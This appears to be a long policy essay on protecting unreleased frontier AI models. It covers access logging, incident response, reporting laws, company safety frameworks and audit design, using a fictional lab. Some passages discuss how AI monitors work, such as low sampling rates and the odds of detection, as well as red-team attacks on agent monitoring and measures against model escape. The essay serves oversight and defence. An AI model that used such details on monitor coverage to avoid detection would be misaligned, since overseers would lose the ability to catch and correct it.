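The prompts in a preview can be very sensitive. A company looking for flaws in its own software may paste in source code and get back a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. An evaluator's prompts contain its test questions, and if the developer reads them, it could train the next model to do well on those questions. Even if it never does, outsiders have less reason to trust the results.

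A developer that saves every prompt to catch intruders creates another target for them. The attackers Dragos found were after what customers had typed, including text from requests marked "zero data retention", which the provider isn't supposed to keep after answering.

False alarms add to the loss of privacy. If Larkfield's staff read the prompts of all 24 people the behavioural detector flags, they will read those of about 20 people who have done nothing wrong.

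Monitoring can also intrude in unexpected ways. MiniMax's system opened links from requests that customers had marked for zero retention. Opening a link in a prompt may give access to a private document or trigger an action, such as confirming a payment. MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism on the affected routes and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from its system opening the links.

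Keeping no prompt text at all also has a drawback, because the developer then has to either believe what intruders say they did or assume the worst. The Discord group, for example, said it had only built simple websites with Mythos, and only the text of its prompts could confirm that.

Larkfield could log the metadata of each request in full but encrypt the text so that reading it requires two keys, one held by Larkfield and the other by Fernhill. After an alert, they would decrypt only the flagged account's text, and they would delete everything else three months after the evaluation. Fernhill could block an investigation into its own conduct by withholding its key, so the contract could name an outside lawyer to hold a copy. Metadata can reveal a good deal even without the text. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

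### The first hours after an alert

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Saturday one of Fernhill's accounts asks for the decoy model, and the alert wakes Larkfield's security engineer.

The engineer first preserves the logs. One command copies the account's records to storage that nobody can alter and saves the details of the open session, which might disappear when the session ends. Larkfield's policy is to revoke a lost credential before asking any questions, so if the copy takes longer than a few seconds, the engineer should revoke the credential first.

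The engineer then closes the account, cancels its keys and tokens, stops its running jobs, and tries one of the cancelled keys to make sure it fails. The engineer also phones the tester, because an email might warn the intruder, who may be reading the tester's inbox. Larkfield has little to gain by watching the intruder for a while to learn more, as some security teams prefer to do. Its logs are already safe, and each hour of waiting would let the intruder collect more of the unreleased model's answers.

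Next the team looks for everything else the intruder reached. It searches the logs for other accounts that used the same device, network address or unusual software. The Dragos researchers made this kind of connection when secrets stolen from two companies turned up on one server. The team should also work backwards from the alert to the first request the tester doesn't recognise, and list every model that returned output to the account from then on. Suppose it finds that the intruder had been using the release candidate since Wednesday, and that a second account had connected from the same address.

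Larkfield then has to decide whether to pause the programme, which depends mostly on whether other accounts have the same weakness. If the intruder stole one tester's laptop, closing the affected accounts is enough. If the intruder found a flaw in the gateway, every account is at risk, and the preview should stop until Larkfield has fixed it. If Larkfield doesn't yet know how the intruder got in, it could suspend the helpful-only version, where misuse would do the most harm, and leave the rest running for a day. A full pause also does harm, because defenders lose time they could have spent fixing flaws.

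Larkfield should tell its partners early, even if the first message is short. The message should explain what happened, what Larkfield doesn't know yet and what the partner should do now. After the Dragos findings, one company that resells MiniMax's models told customers to treat any secrets they had sent to those models as leaked, and to replace exposed keys and passwords. Fernhill could act on similar advice the same morning.

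OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes such a response. Three days after Dragos published its study, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, taken zero-retention status away from 125 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a provider's model) and notified all potentially affected customers. Some of the 125 endpoints lost the status only as a precaution, with no finding against them. OpenRouter said it was adapting the researchers' method for its own tests, and endpoints had to pass verification to regain their status. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, so customers couldn't easily tell whether they were the three Dragos had found to be breached.

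### When the weights are gone

If an intruder has copied the weights, revoking their access does not affect the copy. It is still worthwhile because it keeps them from returning to copy the next checkpoint.

Speed matters most if the copying is still under way. An egress limit may give the team hours or days to cut the connection, and an incomplete copy is worth much less than a complete one. The team then has to establish which version of the model the thief took and what that version can do, because that determines whom to warn.

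Pausing may also be the wrong response. If a thief has Larkfield's flaw-finding model, stopping the preview would take the model away from the defenders and leave the attacker with it. Larkfield should probably fix the hole and give more defenders access as quickly as it safely can. It should also tell the government early, because investigators may be able to find the thief or warn likely targets, which a company can't do alone.

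Larkfield could ask websites to remove a copy that appears online. That may slow its spread, but it can't reach private machines.

### What the law requires developers to report

Larkfield may also have to tell a regulator. The main rules in California and New York cover only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition. Both laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises. In New York, that means an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or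 serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The code sets its own deadlines for serious incidents and lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
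|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Are stolen weights reportable? | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

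The deadlines for imminent danger come from New York's RAISE Act and an analysis for the California Legislature. Law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes the tension between New York's separate standard and the federal government's wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

If Larkfield discovered a reportable incident at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to report to New York by 09:00 on Thursday and to California by 16 March. New York's initial report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report later, so it must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

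### Would query access count?

Neither state law would require a report in a case like Mythos, in which outsiders query an unreleased model for two weeks and build websites. They never access the weights, and nobody gets hurt.

Suppose instead that an intruder uses a stolen login to plan an attack in which one person dies. Querying a model doesn't seem to count as access to its weights, although a lawyer might argue that it does. New York's Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, and someone who sends prompts never receives any of those. The rule on catastrophic risk doesn't cover this case either, since one death is far below its threshold.

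Query access could qualify if the harm were enormous, for example if the model gave an intruder expert help with a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people. A cyberattack is less likely to qualify. New York's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs might fall outside it even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

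The theft of a model's weights may not have to be reported either. If government hackers copied Larkfield's weights and did nothing visible with them, neither law's rule on weights would apply until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be of little use. New York's Act also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes models trained with less, however dangerous they are.

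The EU code is stricter about weights, but a developer could argue that a few stolen logins are not a "serious cybersecurity breach". The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer might also dispute whether it has to report an incident in a preview without European customers.

The narrow definitions have some justification. If every misused login had to be reported within 72 hours, regulators would receive many trivial reports and developers would have a reason not to look closely for misuse. This justification doesn't extend to stolen weights, because such a theft would be rare, serious and impossible to undo. Hurel and colleagues note that there is still no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse or exploitation of models, so outsiders mostly learn about such cases from journalists or the companies.

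A developer can close part of the gap with its own promises. New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. The state can fine them for breaking it, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If Larkfield were large enough to be covered and promised in its framework to report unauthorised query access within a week, the promise would become enforceable, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave it out. Larkfield could make the same promise in its contracts with partners and its testing agreements with governments, and negotiate the consequences of breaking it with them.

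## Judging whether the safeguards are sufficient

Board members, regulators and partners mostly see what a company has promised, because developers publish policies much more readily than test results. Anyone who has to decide whether a pre-release model is well enough protected should ask whether there is evidence that each safeguard has been put in place and tested, or only that it has been promised.

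### Promised, installed and tested

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the security controls it planned to build, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans, which it called non-binding, included requiring a colleague's approval before anyone could reach the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and simulating attacks by insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had more than 100 security controls, including the two-person approval it had planned, but outsiders had only the company's word for this. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of any simulated insider attack.

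An outside tester from METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The test still gives an assessor better evidence than no test would, because the assessor can ask which vulnerabilities remain.

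An installed control may also cover very little. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only 0.2% of a broad category of internal API traffic, and the hacking incidents that led the company to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in that category. If the monitor samples each call independently, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of reading at least one of 100 calls made by an agent or an intruder in that category. For 1,000 calls the chance is about 86%, but the monitor still has to flag what it reads as a problem.

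Real incidents test controls too. When Anthropic learned in April that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission, it contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The response was good, but the route had been open for several weeks, as The Next Web reported, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. In July it began searching its evaluation records for break-ins two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught those incidents. Anthropic's records were good enough for it to find the incidents once it looked, but it had no alarm to prompt the search.

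### What the three companies promise

Anthropic's main promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

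Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current security standard for model weights, ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 security, which should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed groups, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to this level of security alone.

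Anthropic also narrowed the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, but mainly by requiring reports about them. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The policy sets no separate security standard for such models. Hacking ability alone doesn't trigger the reporting rule, because it isn't one of the policy's four threat models. A model like Mythos Preview could therefore be dangerous mainly for its hacking skills without crossing any threshold in the policy, although Anthropic did hold Mythos Preview back from general release.

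Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets specific security goals. As of October 2026, the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of insider threats and intrusions. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public roadmap, so outsiders may struggle to judge whether it has met the July 2027 goal.

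The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, correctly objects that these are goals rather than commitments, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its arguments for safety are good enough. But the roadmap has a public log of changes, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. An outsider can see, for example, that the company postponed the first phase of a prototype high-security research environment from May to September, then declared the goal broadly achieved without building the physical security that the original goal included.

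OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers unreleased models more directly. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. According to the passages in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model that reaches High needs "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is still developing it. Section 4.4 adds further safeguards for models at Critical or on course for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the details of these extra measures, including when and how OpenAI would apply them, are vague or missing. An assessor can't check whether a control is "appropriate" without knowing what OpenAI means by it.

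Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties security to a model's abilities. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends security levels on RAND's scale, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | Policy 3.4 (July 2026); roadmap (October 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
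| Weights | ASL-3; SL4 only as an industry recommendation | "Appropriate" controls from High upwards | Recommended levels based on RAND's |
| Internal models | Public analysis of the riskiest | Security controls during development, from High upwards | Safety reviews for some large-scale internal use |
| Partners and contractors | Separate practices for some evaluators; contractors appear in the industry recommendations | Separate contracts | No specific rules apparent |
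| Can hacking skills alone trigger the rules? | No | Yes | Yes |

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests, verify the isolation each time and monitor the model live. These practices are designed mainly to stop a model from escaping, and do less to stop a person from using a borrowed login to access one.

A developer could keep every promise in the table and still let a contractor query an unreleased model by specifying its name. An assessor will learn more about query access from partner contracts and the developer's server settings than from any of these frameworks. The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026, so an assessor should check for the latest version.

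### What the outside ratings measure

The most detailed public scoring is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI compared 12 companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations, they gave a score, the quotation behind it and their reasons, so readers can pinpoint any judgement they disagree with.

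Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use, which seems right. One member of the team, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that the criteria came from, so the benchmark partly reflects SaferAI's own view of good risk management.

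The scores rate written commitments, and the researchers warn that practice may differ. They checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. Measures against theft are only part of one of the four areas scored, so a high total is weak evidence that breaking in would be hard. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

The findings on oversight are probably the most useful for a board member. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. A board can fix both without waiting for new research.

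In December 2025, METR made a simpler comparison by counting what each company's policy included. Eleven of the 12 policies covered the security of model weights, and eight gave conditions for halting development. These counts show only whether a company has written something on the subject.

The 2026 estimate that leading companies are near SL3 has a much weaker basis. It comes from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which gives no method for it. The essay cites RAND's definition of SL3, notes that some of Anthropic's published controls are closer to SL4, and treats Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026 as signs of a low baseline.

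Published lists of controls can't establish a security level. The obvious test is to hire the kind of team that SL3 is supposed to stop and have it try to break in, but no leading developer appears to have published the result of such a test. A single estimate for the whole industry also hides differences within each company, such as Anthropic's weaker protection against insiders. The estimate is an informed opinion, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as an audit finding.

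### What an audit should include

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, the lowest being an audit of one system over a limited time and the highest being continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

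Existing rules also call for outside checks but leave many details open. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes outside security reviews and simulated attacks, and Gardhouse and colleagues call its cybersecurity demands extensive. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much auditors find will depend on whether they may try to break into the developers' systems or only read documents.

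Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. A fuller review of a risk report is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can also require a review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private. The terms of a full public review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see an almost unredacted report and publish their disagreements. However, they review the company's reasoning, and the terms don't call for them to test its systems by attacking them.

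An auditor should test the safeguards on a pre-release model by trying the routes outsiders have actually used to gain access. At Larkfield, the fictional lab, the auditor could take an ordinary tester's account at Fernhill, the outside evaluator, with Fernhill's consent, and spend two days trying to reach anything the account shouldn't have access to. Only two people at Larkfield would know about the test, so the staff on call would respond as they would to a real intruder. The target should be a decoy, so that a successful test doesn't expose the real model. The auditor should record which requests the servers refused, which alerts went off and how long it took somebody to phone. The auditor should then repeat the test from the portal where 3,000 contractors rate answers, since careless or dishonest account holders are most likely to be found there.

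The auditor should also check who still has access. It can check all 25 of Fernhill's testers, but for the portal's 3,000 accounts it needs a random sample. Suppose that 2% of the accounts, or 60, belong to people who have left or changed jobs. A sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them. Finding none wouldn't prove that every account is up to date. If 3% of the accounts, or 90, were out of date, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The auditor should draw the sample from the server's own records, because a list that Larkfield prepares for the audit may leave out accounts that Larkfield has forgotten.

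In a revocation drill, the auditor declares a test key stolen, without warning, and measures the time until the last successful request made with that key, its tokens or any job it started. One drill should take place at night or on a weekend. Anthropic's 90 minutes in April is a useful public comparison, though a drill with a known key should be faster than a real incident.

Audits should time detection separately from response. An audit that times only the response could give a high mark to a developer that is slow to detect unauthorised access. Outsiders had access to Mythos Preview for about 336 hours, and the response took only 1.5 of them. Halving the response time would have made almost no difference, while an alert on the first day would have prevented nearly all the use.

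### How much security to demand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should immediately raise security for their riskiest internal models to about SL4. It cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If a stolen model can be used that quickly, security added a year after the model is built is too late. A stricter version of this view would require SL4 before a company starts training such a model, since the weights can be stolen as soon as the first checkpoint is saved.

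Anthropic largely agrees about the level of security that is eventually needed. Its industry recommendations call for roughly SL4 at two of its thresholds, so much of the dispute is about who has to act first and what it would cost.

Stronger security takes staff away from other work. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. That effort was for general hardening, and Anthropic still doesn't claim it can stop state attackers. Advocates of SL4 can reply that most teams had met their targets by early summer, which suggests that a company can improve its security quickly when its leaders make it the priority.

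Both sides can also cite the prototype research environment. In May, after early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built the prototype and begun putting the necessary controls into production, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Most of the work went into test environments for measuring how much productivity researchers would lose, but the public update gives no figure. A regulator should ask for that figure because it would help to settle the dispute.

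Staff may leave if the work becomes too unpleasant, and losing its best security engineers to a laxer rival doesn't make a company safer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests flexible working and counselling for staff under pressure. Its better suggestion is to apply the strictest rules to only a few models, so that most researchers can work as before. This gets harder as more staff depend on the strongest internal model every day.

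Strict security can also reduce independent scrutiny. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, and they resumed only under the new practices. A small evaluator may not be able to afford hardened test environments and constant monitoring. The developer can provide the environment or pay for it, but the evaluator then depends more on the company it is assessing.

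The objection about competitors is the hardest to answer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but it judges that evidence itself.

This objection is a stronger argument against a long pause than against protecting weights better. A lab that fears careless rivals has a particular reason to stop them from stealing its model, since a theft could suddenly erase its lead. The other side can reply that a lab that spends two years on security may lose its lead in that time.

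A regulator could reasonably require SL4 for the weights of the few most dangerous models, with a deadline and an outside test, and let less risky work continue in the meantime. Requiring it immediately for every training run would probably stop frontier development at any company that obeyed. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it openly as a pause. Whatever the requirement for weights, companies should still tightly control who can query a pre-release model. Checking permissions, removing old accounts and cutting off stolen keys cost little compared with SL4 and barely slow research.

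### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with only one day should start with the permission check and the revocation drill, because neither relies on what the company says about itself.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which copies of the model exist, including versions that will never go on sale? | A dated inventory that the assessor compares with the servers | A list of product names |
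| Which attackers are the safeguards meant to stop, and which has the company excluded? | A written scope, with the excluded risks signed off by the board | A statement that security is "industry-leading" |
| Does the server check every account's permission for every model? | Refusals that the assessor gets from a real partner account | A screenshot of the settings |
| Who outside the company has access today, and do they all still need it? | A random sample from the server's records, checked with each employer | The partner's original list of names |
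| How quickly can the company cut someone off? | Times from unannounced drills, including one at night | A written response plan |
| How did the company learn of its last few incidents? | A log with the time of first access, the time of discovery and who noticed | The number of incidents |
| How much of the traffic does monitoring cover? | The share for each type of traffic, and the results of planted test cases | Confirmation that monitoring exists |
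| How long would it take to copy out the weights? | The egress cap, the compressed size and a measured trial transfer, under a confidentiality agreement | Confirmation that a cap exists |
| Do partners' systems meet the agreed terms? | The latest isolation test from each partner, with the name of the person who checked it | A signed contract |
| What did the last independent attack break, and has the company fixed it? | The testers' own report and the result of a second attempt | A certificate or a summary by the company |
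| Who can delay the launch if a safeguard fails? | A named person with that authority, and a record of a case in which someone used it | A policy that says the company "may" pause |
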